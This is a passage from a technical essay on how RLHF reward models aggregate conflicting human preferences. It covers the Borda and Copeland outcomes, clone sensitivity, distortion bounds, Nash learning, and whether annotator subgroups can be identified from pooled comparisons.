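The second point is persuasive for a chatbot's tone but does not help with a budget. The last is plausible, but people may agree easily because general words leave the dispute unsettled. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, cites findings that a substantial share of preference labels cover cases where the stated principles conflict or favor neither response. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) argues that annotators have a great deal of unexamined discretion in applying principles. Ten people could all endorse "be honest and kind" and still split six to four over the business plan. Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, concludes that static documents such as constitutions are not enough, and that AI systems should follow a society's shared norms as they change.

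Kazeev and Phan object that people with harmful values may negotiate harmful standards. Contractualists can answer that an agreement counts only if it is fair and the people making it are reasonable, but they then need to decide what is reasonable before the negotiation starts. So they too need something like a floor, and Kazeev and Phan need a process for revising theirs.

Moving the dispute to this level still changes what people have to argue about. A resident who prefers P must defend a general standard for budgets to the four who would lose by it, and "most of us like it" is a weak defense. If the residents remain divided, the town will still have to vote.

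## What rule pooled training applies to disagreement

Defenders of aggregate targets want an explicit rule that people can inspect and contest. A developer who pools feedback and fits the Bradley–Terry formula to it has usually not chosen such a rule, but the fit still resolves every disagreement. Under ideal conditions, it does so as the Borda rule, a respectable voting method, would. But the result here depends on which responses annotators happened to compare.

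### Why the fitted scores follow the Borda rule

For a given prompt, the developer draws random pairs from a pool of possible responses for annotators to compare. A response's Borda score is the average share of people who prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative. If the developer draws every response equally often, these scores rank the responses in the same order as a Borda election would.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applied an older mathematical result to RLHF. If comparisons are unlimited and the reward model can give each response any score, the fitted scores rank responses by Borda score. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Here, r(y) is the score of response y, P(y, z) is the share of people who prefer y to z, and D(z) is how often the developer draws z. A comparison of a response with itself counts as a tie, worth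 one half.

1. The fit penalizes each comparison by −log of the probability that the formula gave to the annotator's actual choice. If r(y) rises slightly, the total penalty changes in proportion to the sum, over all z, of D(z) × [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z)]. This is the predicted share minus the actual share, averaged over the alternatives.
2. At the best fit, no small change in any score reduces the penalty, so the sum is zero for every response. The average share that the model predicts for y therefore equals the actual average, which is y's Borda score.
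3. Let f(t) be the average share that the model predicts for a response with score t, that is, the sum of D(z) × σ(t − r(z)). The function f is the same for every response, and it rises with t because each of its terms does.
4. Since y's Borda score equals f(r(y)), a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher fitted score, and the reverse.

The fit therefore gets each response's average right but can get individual pairwise comparisons wrong. Suppose 55 of 100 people rank three responses, from best to worst, as A, B, C, and the other 45 rank them B, C, A. The developer compares each pair equally often.

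| Contest | Actual share | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 37% |
| A over C | 55% | 73% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

A majority prefers A to each of the other two responses, but B gets the highest reward because it has the highest Borda score: B scores (0.45 + 1)/2 = 0.725, A scores (0.55 + 0.55)/2 = 0.55, and C scores (0.45 + 0)/2 = 0.225. The reward model's two predictions for A average 55%, as the proof requires, although it predicts that A loses to B. Later training enlarges B's lead. If the starting model gives the three responses equally often and β, which controls how strongly training favors high rewards, is 5, the trained model gives B about 93% of the time.

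If the developer removes C from the pool, A beats B by 55 to 45 and gets the higher reward. Even with C in the pool, if A and B appear equally often, B gets the higher reward only when C makes up more than a tenth of the responses drawn. The pool often comes from the developer's own models, so a new model that rarely writes C could shift the higher reward from B to A even if people's preferences stay the same.

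Real training only roughly meets the ideal conditions. Annotators compare a tiny fraction of possible responses, and one set of parameters has to score all of them. So the Borda rule is a better guide to the direction in which pooling settles disagreements than to how any particular reward model will behave.

### What changes when a majority vote comes first

According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model, treating the minority's labels as noise. Every share above one half becomes 1, and every share below one half becomes 0. The same proof applies to the new labels, but a response's average is now the share of rival responses it beats by majority. Ranking responses by this average is the Copeland rule. In the example, A beats both rivals and scores 1, B beats one and scores 1/2, and C scores 0. A wins whether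 or not C is in the pool.

When labels are only 0 and 1, the fit can keep improving as the scores move apart without limit. In their version of the theorem, Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty for large scores, which keeps the scores finite without changing their order.

The Copeland result also requires many people to judge each pair. With a single annotator per pair, that person's choice is the majority, so the result is again the Borda order. If three annotators from a population with the same 55–45 split judge each pair, the majority label favors A over B about 57% of the time instead of 55%, and B still wins. A takes the lead only at about 19 annotators per pair, far more than most datasets have.

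Voting first also discards the size of each majority, so the unanimous preference for B over C counts no more than the ten-point margin for A over B. A developer who thinks large majorities deserve more weight than narrow ones has a reason to prefer Borda.

### Whether the Borda winner is a good compromise

B is the first or second choice of all 100 people, while 45 of them rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda's main attraction as favoring responses that do well against many alternatives and penalizing those that divide people. For a chatbot that knows nothing about its users, a widely acceptable response may be a better default than one that a narrow majority loves and everyone else dislikes.

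An opponent can object that C should not affect the choice between A and B, since everybody thinks C is worse than B. A defender of Borda can reply that the rankings of C provide information about how strongly people prefer A or B. The 45 rank A below even C, which suggests that they dislike A a good deal, whereas the 55 rank B directly after A. This reply is reasonable if the pool is a fair sample of the responses people might get. If C was included by chance, how strongly the 45 appear to dislike A is partly due to chance.

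Critics also say that the rule favors bland responses over distinctive ones. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example with three equally common types of user. One type strongly wants long summaries, another strongly wants short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries each have a higher average value than medium ones, but medium summaries have the highest Borda score, though they win only about 50.3% of their comparisons with either alternative.

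Borda can do more harm when a minority has far more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training lowers the reward for mentioning it, which saves the majority a small inconvenience but deprives poorer students of information they need to pay for college. This happens because Borda counts only how each person ranks the responses, so the gap between two adjacent responses counts the same whether the difference matters to that person a little or a great deal.

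Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring intensity also has a benefit, because a rule that catered to whoever had the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also show that the issue disappears if the differences among people are like random noise with the same distribution for every response, in which case pooling ranks responses by their average value. The Pell Grant case violates that condition because people differ much more about the grant than about other content.

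Borda also gives annotators a reason to misstate their preferences. If 36 of the 55 people who like A pretend to prefer C to B, B's score falls from 0.725 to 0.545 and A wins with 0.55. Paid annotators who never use the product have little reason to do this, but an organized group of users rating a chatbot's answers might.

### How near-duplicates and sampling change the result

A language model often writes the same answer in many slightly different wordings. Suppose the pool contains nine wordings of A and one each of B and C, all equally likely to appear, and that people are evenly split between any two wordings of A. Each wording of A then has a Borda score of 0.51 and B has 0.505, so A wins, whereas B won when each response had one wording. The extra wordings change the winner because B loses narrowly to each of them, and its unanimous win over C becomes a smaller part of its average.

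In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that standard reward learning has this weakness even when the copies are only approximate. They also demonstrate it with responses to the prompt "Describe Paris". A language model wrote descriptions that emphasized food, art or romance, and simulated three types of annotator who valued those topics differently. A reward model trained on the original comparisons gave descriptions of romance the highest average reward. After the researchers added near-duplicates, descriptions of art did.

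Procaccia and colleagues propose a fix that gives less weight to responses that resemble others. Software represents each response as a point in space, with similar responses close together. A response's weight is the share of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other response in the pool. In one illustration, a response has a weight of 0.375. After a near-duplicate is added beside it, their combined weight is 0.42, and the other responses lose only a little. The researchers prove that if people's preferences change smoothly across the space, adding a close enough copy barely changes any reward. In the Paris experiment, the average rewards for the three topics stayed roughly the same.

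The repair stops copies from counting as extra evidence, but somebody still has to decide what makes two responses similar and how far the space extends. These choices now determine the winner, as the sampling did before. For example, if A and B have equal weights, B wins whenever C's region covers more than a tenth of the space. Procaccia and colleagues also say that their experiment does not show how often near-duplicates cause problems in practice. They add that the theory assumes many comparisons of each pair, whereas a generated response may appear in only one comparison.

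Shirali and colleagues tested how often sampling matters using 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They treated the answer options as competing responses and estimated how political groups valued them. Changing how often each option appeared could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top option for 136. For half of those 306 questions, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability from one set of options to another was enough to change the ranking. The test gives only a rough idea, because survey answers such as "very likely" and "not at all likely" are a loose stand-in for chatbot responses.

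### How a reward model can overrule everyone

Borda never ranks a response below one that everybody likes less when each response has its own score, but a real reward model can. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies linear reward models, which score a response by a weighted sum of its measured features. It proves that fitting such a model with Bradley–Terry, or with a wide range of similar penalties, can violate unanimity, the requirement that a response everyone prefers to another must score higher.

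A simple example has four responses, each described by two features. Sixty percent of people give the features weights of 1 and 3, and the other 40% give them weights of −1 and 0. Each person compares every pair of responses and always picks the one that scores higher under their own weights.

| Response | Features | Score for the 60% | Score for the 40% | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2, 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.50 |
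| X | 1, 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.32 |
| Y | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | −0.01, 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 | −0.001 |

Everybody prefers Z to Y, but the fitted weights, about 0.19 and 0.13, rank Y first. People disagree about every other pair, and those disagreements determine the weights because the responses in those pairs differ so much in their features. Y and Z have almost identical features, so ranking them correctly would barely improve the fit for that pair, and the necessary change in weights would worsen the fit for others. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) note in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that Ge and colleagues' published proof contains one incorrect value, which can be corrected without changing the result.

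Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that unanimity can fail even with more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and simple neural networks of any fixed width with bounded parameters. They see the problem as most relevant when a few written principles act as the voters. Thousands of annotators will seldom all agree, but principles such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness may easily all favor one response over another, and that response can still get the lower reward.

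The known constructions involve pairs that differ only slightly in the model's features, so ranking them wrongly often makes little difference. The error matters when that slight difference is important to people, as when a missing "not" reverses a medical instruction. The proofs show that such failures are possible but give no estimate of how common they are.

Researchers have tried several repairs:

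- Ge and colleagues first replaced individual labels with majority votes. This makes a linear model follow the majority on every pair whenever a linear ranking can do so, but they proved that no linear rule based only on majority results can guarantee unanimity.
- They then designed a rule that fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it takes the response with the best Copeland score that a linear model can place there without contradicting a unanimous preference. This satisfies both requirements, but it assumes that a linear model can represent each annotator's own ranking.
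- Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual training and change the data. Unanimity holds for linear models if comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly and the compared responses are always equally far apart. Real data won't be this regular, and the reward can still contradict a consistent set of majority preferences.
- Nasipuri and colleagues let each response's score deviate from the linear formula by as little as the requirements allow. New responses have no such adjustment, so a second version also penalizes errors in the linear part. On one real dataset, that part had 16.12% fewer violations than an ordinary linear fit, which leaves most of them in place.

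### How much average welfare comparisons can lose

A developer who accepts everything above and wants only a response with high average value may still be unable to identify one from the comparisons. In the A, B, C example, suppose the 55 value A at 1, B at 0.1 and C at 0, and the 45 value B at 0.1, C at 0.05 and A at 0. A's average is 0.55 and B's is 0.1. Now suppose instead that the 55 value B at 0.9, and the 45 value B at 1 and C at 0.5. B's average rises to 0.945, while A's stays at 0.55. If people always choose what they value more, both populations produce the same comparisons, so any rule that uses only those comparisons must give the same answer for both.

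Distortion measures how much average utility can be lost this way. It is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility that any model could achieve to the average utility that a method achieves. A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost, and a distortion of 5 means that a method may achieve only a fifth of what was possible. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated it for several methods in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a person prefers response y to response z with probability σ(k × (utility of y − utility of z)). A higher k means that people more reliably choose the response they value more. At k = 10, a utility gap of 0.1 gives a 73% chance of picking the better response, and a gap of 1 makes it nearly certain.

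Their central quantity is

d = (k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k)),

which is close to k/2 unless k is small. With unlimited data, the bounds are as follows.

| Method | Training free to move any distance from the starting model | Training held close to the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least d | At least d |
| RLHF | At most d², and at least about k for large k | Can grow exponentially with k |
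| Nash learning | d | d |

At k = 10, no method can guarantee a distortion below about 5, and the upper bound for freely moving RLHF is about 25. The general limit exists because a strong preference makes a choice only slightly more predictable than a moderate one does. Suppose about 32% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the rest value the special response at 0 and all others at 0.1. With k = 10, every comparison splits about evenly, so the comparisons don't distinguish the special response from the others, even though its average utility is more than four times theirs.

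The exponential result depends on a mismatch between the responses annotators compare and those the starting model usually gives. Gölz and colleagues construct a case in which annotators mostly compare other responses with one that the starting model almost never gives. The fit ranks the remaining responses by how they fare against that rare one, and training has to choose among responses that the fit has ranked badly. Developers who draw comparisons from the model they are training avoid this mismatch, and nobody has yet determined RLHF's distortion in that case. But if the developer chooses the two responses in a pair together rather than independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit for a given k.

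The same analysis applies to LMArena's rankings of language models. Gölz and colleagues are concerned that the site shows new and highly ranked models more often, because the choice of which models to pair can affect which one ranks first.

These distortion bounds describe worst cases, so they do not predict how much a typical group of users would lose. They also measure welfare by average utility, so someone who cares most about the worst-off would not accept low distortion as proof that a method is fair.

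### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

One repair compares responses in pairs instead of giving each a single score. In the underlying game, two players each pick a response, and each player's payoff is the share of people who prefer their response minus the share who prefer the other. Players may pick at random, with probabilities they choose. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities that no rival choice beats on average. Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to whole language models. Halpern and colleagues describe how developers approximate it by training a model on comparisons between its responses and those of its earlier versions.

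In the A, B, C example, the maximal lottery always gives A, because A beats each of the others. Removing C or drawing it more often doesn't change this, because the method uses the share for each pair rather than an average over the pool. In the earlier example of circular majority preferences, the lottery gives each of the three answers a third of the time.

Nash learning also achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee when each person makes one comparison. Gölz and colleagues prove this for any starting model, any limit on how far training may move from it, and any way of drawing the pairs that gives every pair some chance of appearing. The proof relies on the resulting model winning, on average, at least half of its comparisons against every other permitted model, including the one with the highest average utility.

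The guarantee does not make A the right answer. Nash learning would still give A in the second population above, where A has an average value of 0.55 and B has 0.945. The guarantee also does not protect an outvoted minority. In the business plan example, the maximal lottery gives blunt advice every time. Exact copies of a response do not affect the lottery, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can, however close they are. And where preferences are circular, two users who ask the same question may get different answers, and neither could find out why.

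### Averaging the rewards of different types of user

Shirali and colleagues target average welfare more directly. They divide people into types, give each type its own reward function, and aim at the average of those functions. They argue for averaging because comparison data cannot show where each type's scale begins. Adding 10 to every score for one type changes none of that type's choices, but it can change which type appears worst off and which response has the highest product of scores. A weighted sum still ranks the responses in the same order, because every response's total rises by the same amount. Shirali and colleagues recommend weighting people equally unless there is a strong reason not to.

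This shows that a developer who wants to act on concern for the worst-off needs something beyond comparisons, such as an agreed baseline from which to measure everyone's gains. It does not show that such concern is mistaken. Shirali and colleagues say the choice of aggregation is a social and policy question, and that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

A developer provably cannot use anonymous comparisons to recover even the ranking by average reward. If the developer knows which pairs of judgments came from the same person, it can estimate how much people differ and partly correct for it. The correction applies to direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model and tends, like RLHF, to rank responses by Borda count.

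If somebody from every type judges every pair, the developer can recover the average reward exactly by learning only from the cases where all the types agree. Suppose one type picks A over B 90% of the time and another picks B over A 75% of the time. Both pick A with probability 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225, and both pick B with probability 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. The ratio of 3 to 1 equals e raised to the sum of the two types' reward gaps, ln 9 − ln 3, so A has the higher average reward. The method discards the other 70% of cases, where the types disagree. With more than three types, Shirali and colleagues prove that every direct method of this kind that is sure to find the average must discard all disagreements. The alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type and average their scores, which uses all the data but costs more.

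In a test with simulated users who liked long, short or medium-length conversations, ordinary pooled reward learning did fairly well, agreeing with the true average on 89.6% of comparisons. Learning only from agreement raised this to 93.9%, but the gain required judgments from every type of user.

The approach leaves the developer to decide what the types are. It also infers how much people care from how consistently they choose, so someone who cares a lot but finds the question hard will look nearly indifferent. This is a practical worry because annotators give inconsistent answers when asked the same question again.

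### What this means for the case for an aggregate

The failures above count against pooling feedback without examining the result. They also undermine the claim that pooling is neutral because every label counts the same. Even with equal counting, the share of C in the pool decided between A and B. The failures don't refute the idea of one combined preference, since Copeland, Nash learning and averaging across types also have aggregate targets.

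A developer could still choose Borda on purpose. It favors broadly acceptable responses, which suits a chatbot's default behavior, where a response that 45% of users rank last is a poor choice. But the pool of responses then becomes part of the rule, so the developer would have to decide which responses belong in it and how often each should appear, just as a town has to decide which budget plans go on the ballot. B is harder to defend in a binding decision, because the 55 can point out that a majority preferred A to every other option. They might accept B anyway if the town had agreed on the Borda rule and the list of plans before anyone knew the result.

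Developers also have to choose a rule before they collect data. Copeland requires many judgments of the same pair, Nash learning requires reliable preference shares for each pair, and averaging across types requires a record of which judgments came from the same person or type. A developer who merges the feedback before choosing a rule may be able to use only Borda.

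## What pooled comparisons can reveal about who disagrees

A developer that has merged its feedback can work out from the pooled comparisons which groups exist and what each wants only if those facts are identifiable, meaning that enough data of that kind would determine them uniquely. If two different populations would produce exactly the same comparisons, the developer cannot find out which population it has by collecting more comparisons of the same kind.

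### A single pair of responses

Suppose annotators compare two responses and half of them choose each. Everyone may be wavering, equally likely to pick either one, or two equal camps may be firmly opposed. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) adds a third possibility, that the responses seemed tied or impossible to compare and everyone guessed because the form required an answer. A developer would want to average out the noise in the first case, adapt to the camps or look for a compromise in the second, and ask a better question in the third. But Saravanan and colleagues prove that no test based on one anonymous choice per person can separate such cases: for any two of them, the test will be wrong at least half the time in at least one.

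Uneven splits have the same problem. Three different populations can all choose the first response 65% of the time:

| Population | Probability of choosing the first response | Pooled share |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups, 70% and 30% | 0.8 and 0.3 | 0.56 + 0.09 = 0.65 |
| Two groups, 50% and 50% | 0.9 and 0.4 | 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.65 |
| One group | 0.65 | 0.65 |

If a share p of people choose the first response with probability a, and the rest choose it with probability b, the pooled share of choices for that response is pa + (1 − p)b. The data give one equation with three unknowns: p, a and b. A million comparisons would fix the 0.65 to within about a tenth of a percentage point, but all three populations would still be possible.

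The difference matters to anyone who wants to protect objectors. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the objecting 30% of the first population score the first response 0.85 below the second, while the objecting half of the second population score it only 0.41 below. The first population therefore has fewer objectors, but their objections are stronger. Saravanan and colleagues calculated the full range of possibilities. A 65% share could mean that everybody has a firm view and 35% are firmly opposed to the first response. It could also mean that 70% have no preference and guess, while the other 30% all favor the first response, so nobody objects to it.

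### A simulation with two opposed subgroups

A model that predicts 65% for everyone has no error on the population as a whole. It still has a within-subgroup error, the average squared distance between its prediction and each group's true probability. This error is 0.7 × 0.15² + 0.3 × 0.35², or about 0.053, for the first population and about 0.063 for the second.

*Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure*, a position paper from a 2026 ICML workshop, reports the same pattern in a simulation. Two subgroups with opposing preferences judge responses by five attributes and choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula. A single reward model fitted to their pooled comparisons has weights near zero because the opposing preferences cancel. Its predictions are typically off by about 9 percentage points for the population but about 25 within the subgroups (squared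 errors of 0.008 and 0.06 to 0.07). In a second test, the ratio of within-subgroup error to aggregate error rose from 1.08 to 4.32 as the subgroups diverged further.

The ratio can be misleading because it grows when the aggregate error shrinks, even if the subgroups are no worse off. In the 0.65 example, the aggregate error is zero, so the ratio is infinite. Showing the two errors side by side is more informative.

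The workshop paper concludes that when subgroups conflict, pooled comparisons cannot determine both the make-up of the subgroups and their preferences, "regardless of sample size". The simulation doesn't establish this. A reward model with one set of weights cannot represent two opposed groups, however informative its training data, so the model could be at fault rather than the data. Showing that the data lack the information requires an example of two different populations that produce identical comparisons.

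Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, give a short proof that pooled comparisons can hide disagreement between annotators. In their example, half the annotators score responses with a set of feature weights β, and the other half with the opposite weights, −β. If the first half choose a response with probability q, the other half choose it with probability 1 − q, and the pooled share is q/2 + (1 − q)/2 = 1/2. This holds for every pair of responses and every β, so the pooled comparisons can't show how strongly the two groups disagree, or whether the groups exist at all.

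Pooled comparisons can also fail to reveal camps with opposite preferences within a larger population. Suppose 40% of annotators share one view. Every pooled share would be the same whether the other 60% were indifferent or split into two opposite camps of 30% each.

### When comparing more responses helps

*On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) seems to contradict the workshop paper. It considers two groups of unknown size, each following the Bradley–Terry formula with its own scores. With five or more responses, the pooled shares for every pair of responses are almost always enough to identify both groups. The exceptions have measure zero, which means that scores and sizes picked at random have zero probability of producing one.

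Counting equations and unknowns makes this plausible. Only score differences matter within a group, so n responses give each group n − 1 unknown scores, and the size of the first group is one more unknown. Four responses give six pooled shares for seven unknowns, while five give ten shares for nine unknowns. The extra pairs help because a single group's score differences must add up consistently across pairs, and mixing two groups generally breaks that consistency in a way that depends on their scores and sizes.

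A system of equations can have several solutions even when it has as many equations as unknowns, so the proof needs more than counting equations and unknowns. Zhang and colleagues rewrote the problem as a system of polynomials. They used algebra software to check one case with five responses and a 30–70 split, and found only the true solution and the same solution with the groups' labels swapped. A general theorem extends this result from one well-behaved case to almost all cases, and adding responses one at a time extends it to larger sets.

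The workshop paper's claim is therefore too broad, because conflicting subgroups can still be identifiable from pooled comparisons. The exceptions, where subgroups can't be identified, include groups of equal size with exactly opposite preferences. This is the kind of conflict that drives a single model's weights to zero.

Populations near an exception are also hard to tell apart. Suppose five responses are evenly spaced from bluntest to most cautious. In one population, 51% of people choose the blunter of two neighboring responses with probability 0.9, and the other 49% choose the more cautious one with the same probability. In another, the split is 55–45 and the probability is only 0.58. Both populations choose the blunter neighbor 50.8% of the time. They differ most when comparing the bluntest response with the most cautious, where 51.0% of the first population's choices and 52.8% of the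 second's favor the bluntest. Detecting that difference reliably would take thousands of comparisons of that one pair. Pooled comparisons can therefore distinguish strong from mild disagreement here in principle, but few developers would collect enough data to do so.

The positive result also rests on assumptions that chatbot feedback seldom meets, including that there are exactly two groups. In *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016) studied a related model in which people rank all the options. They proved that k groups are not identifiable in general from 2k − 1 or fewer options, so with three groups, rankings of five responses are not enough to rule out every ambiguity. A developer doesn't know how many groups there are and would have to choose a number before fitting a model.

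Zhang and colleagues also assume that everyone in a group has the same scores. Software set to find two groups will report two even if tastes vary continuously. They take the exact pooled share for every pair as given, and set aside limits on samples and computing time. But annotators often see just two responses to a prompt, and one pair can never reveal two groups. A reward model can connect different prompts through features that their responses share, but any groups it finds depend on those features being the ones people care about.

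### Questions that reveal disagreement

Developers can avoid much of this difficulty by collecting slightly more data, most simply by asking the same person the same question twice. In all three populations with a 65% share, two randomly chosen people disagree 45.5% of the time. A randomly chosen person asked twice gives conflicting answers 45.5% of the time if there is a single group, 35% with the 70–30 split, and 33% with the 50–50 split. The rate would be zero if everyone held a firm view.

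Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between those two rates measures lasting disagreement, because it equals exactly half the variance, across people, in how strongly each leans toward one response. Asking each person twice therefore separates individual wavering from lasting disagreement between people. It is less good at distinguishing one pattern of disagreement from another, because 35% and 33% are close and two answers per person give only two equations for three unknowns. A third answer would give the third equation. The method also assumes that people answer afresh each time. Annotators who remember their first choice and repeat it will look more decided than they are.

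An option to abstain reveals the share of people who would rather not choose, but not whether the rest disagree persistently. Saravanan and colleagues therefore need both abstentions and repeated comparisons to recover everything in their model. In their simulations, software had to choose whether to average out a disagreement, personalize or ask again. With ordinary choices alone, it did little better than chance. Adding repeated comparisons identified the cases that called for personalization, and adding abstentions identified those that called for another question. Only the combination reliably identified all three kinds of case.

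The simulations used 512 ordinary choices per question and at most 64 repeats and 64 answers with the option to abstain. For comparable cases, the paper's mathematical guarantee requires about 36,000 ordinary choices and 9,000 repeats to be right 95% of the time on a single question. The guarantee is conservative, but simulated annotators are more predictable than real ones. An abstention may reflect boredom or a wish to avoid a sensitive topic, and Saravanan and colleagues do not assume that every abstention means the responses are incomparable.

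Asking each person to make two different comparisons can provide much of the same information without relying on people to forget their first answer. Suppose each annotator chooses between a blunt and a cautious answer about one business plan, then between a similar pair about another plan, and the votes split evenly both times. If there are two firm camps, everyone who chose the blunt answer the first time does so again, but if everyone is wavering, only half do. The developer can tell these cases apart only by recording which answers came from the same person.

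Ge, Halpern and colleagues prove a general version in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026). In their model, each person scores responses by weighting their features and always chooses the response with the higher score. One comparison per person identifies the average weights but not how people vary around them. Two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of weights.

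This result partly justifies pooling, because a developer needs only the average weights to find the response with the highest total score. However, the model gives everyone's weights the same overall size, which assumes that all people care equally. Shirali and colleagues let people differ in how much they care, and proved that anonymous comparisons may then not reveal even the ranking by average reward.

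Another approach is to ask each person to pick the best of three. In the town's budget example, 60% of residents rank the plans P, Q, R and 40% rank them R, Q, P, so every pair of plans splits 60–40. In a second town, 20% of residents rank the plans P, Q, R and the other 80% are spread evenly over all six possible orders, so every pair also splits 60–40. But if residents picked the best of the three, nobody in the first town would choose Q, while about 27% in the second would.

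In *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025), Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues use such choices to calculate how common each full ranking is. The share of people who rank the plans P, Q, R equals the share who prefer Q to R minus the share whose favorite is Q, which gives 60% in the first town and about 33% in the second. The researchers also prove that if people's values for different responses follow a joint normal distribution, best-of-three choices, unlike pairwise choices, identify that distribution, including which responses the same people tend to like.

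Chidambaram and colleagues cite a similar theorem for people who weigh features and choose with some randomness. If many people each choose once among three responses, their choices can identify the whole distribution of weights, provided that the responses vary enough and that people's tastes don't affect which responses they see. Data from a chatbot's own users would violate the second condition, because users write the prompts that lead to the responses.

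Their experiment tested how well this works in practice, using simulated users with one of three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each user made one choice among short self-descriptions such as "act wild and crazy". Software guessed each user's type, trained a separate model for each type, used the models to improve the guesses, and repeated these steps. With choices between two options, the best model for each of the opposed personalities predicted 51.5% and 55.0% of choices correctly. With three options, the figure was 58.4% for both, while accuracy for the third personality fell from 65.1% to 63.4%. Models trained on plentiful data with the true labels reached 71% to 77%. A third option made the opposed groups easier to find, as the theory predicts, but most of the gap between their models and those trained with the true labels remained.

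Another route is to collect many answers from each person and keep them linked. In a second experiment, Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users from four countries who each answered 32 opinion questions. Their method was about as accurate without anyone's country as training with the countries given. However, one ordinary model for everybody came close to both, so this test could show little advantage for any method. To recover one person's weights exactly from paired choices, a developer would need at least as many varied comparisons as the reward model has features, which is impractical for a large model.

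### Calibrated rewards without identities

Developers who have no annotator identities can still represent disagreement, though they can't find out who disagrees. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues do this with calibrated sets of reward models that reproduce the annotators' split on each pair. They accept that nobody can recover the true distribution of preferences from such data.

Finding a perfect set is computationally hard even for a single prompt, so the researchers build an approximate one step by step. They train the first reward model on the share of annotators who chose each response, rather than on the majority's choice. They then train the next model on the remaining error, readjust the weights, and repeat. On four datasets, two to four reward models often matched the splits on new prompts better than any single model that always picks the majority's choice, and the gains tapered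 off at about six.

That benchmark is easy to beat, because a model that always predicts the majority choice in effect predicts 100% agreement where annotators split 60–40. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model can predict 60%, but the set adds several consistent points of view. The four datasets averaged between 3.5 and 10 judgments per comparison, and in the dataset with 10, the judgments came from scoring models rather than people.

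A calibrated set of reward models can misrepresent how people are divided. Two reward models, one ranking the budget plans P, Q, R with a weight of 60% and the other ranking them R, Q, P with a weight of 40%, match every pairwise split in both towns. They describe the first town's residents exactly, but in the second town only 33% of residents hold the first ranking and 13% the second. A chatbot that presented these rankings as the second town's two sides would report a conflict that doesn't exist. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that matching pairwise splits doesn't guarantee the right shares for choices among three or more options, and that guaranteeing those shares would require rankings or best-of-several choices.

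The researchers also show that a developer can remove extreme reward models from a set without losing much calibration. This guards against a version of the chatbot that nearly everyone would reject. But they judge how extreme a model is by how often it disagrees with the population, so a model that reflects a small group's unusual but sincere views could also be removed.

### Why protecting objectors takes individual data

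Borda, Copeland and Nash learning need only pooled shares, but rules that protect people with strong objections need more information. In an example from Halpern and colleagues' survey, one response is worth 2 to everybody, and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but a welfare function that gives extra weight to the worst-off ranks the first response higher. With only one comparison per person, a developer cannot tell which response is which, because an even split looks the same whether people are indifferent or strongly divided.

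The two towns show that the problem extends to rules based only on rankings. In both, P beats each of the other plans by 60–40, so a majority vote picks it. Under the proportional veto, the 40% of residents who rank P last in the first town can block it. In the second town, the 27% who rank P last would have to prefer more than 73% of the plans to it, but they prefer only two-thirds, so P is not blocked. A developer with only the pooled comparisons could not tell whether the objectors can block P.

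The case for an aggregate target therefore doesn't justify pooling the data. If anything, a developer who wants one decision that everyone can accept has more reason to keep individual answers than one who is content with majority rule, and systems that write consensus statements do keep them. If the data keep each party's answers separate, as Zhong and colleagues require, a developer can compare the decisions that give the highest total, the highest product and the best result for the worst-off party. Pooling the data at the start removes the last two options.

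Individual data doesn't have to include names. A ranked election keeps each ballot whole without recording who cast it, and a random code is enough to link one annotator's answers. A best-of-three question doesn't require linking answers at all. The privacy risk grows with the number of linked answers, since a long record of someone's opinions may identify them without a name. Saravanan and colleagues would collect repeated answers for only a small part of the data and leave the rest as ordinary anonymous comparisons.

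## Evidence on how the choice changes what models do

A developer who keeps individual answers still has to decide how to use them in training. The best test of the two targets would train the same model toward each one, using the same set of judgments, and ask everyone affected how well the results served them. The studies below each cover part of that comparison. Some vary how training treats conflicting ratings, some measure how narrow models' answers are, and others examine how well software predicts the responses of people with unusual views or what happens when a chatbot has information about its user.

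### Five treatments of the same ratings

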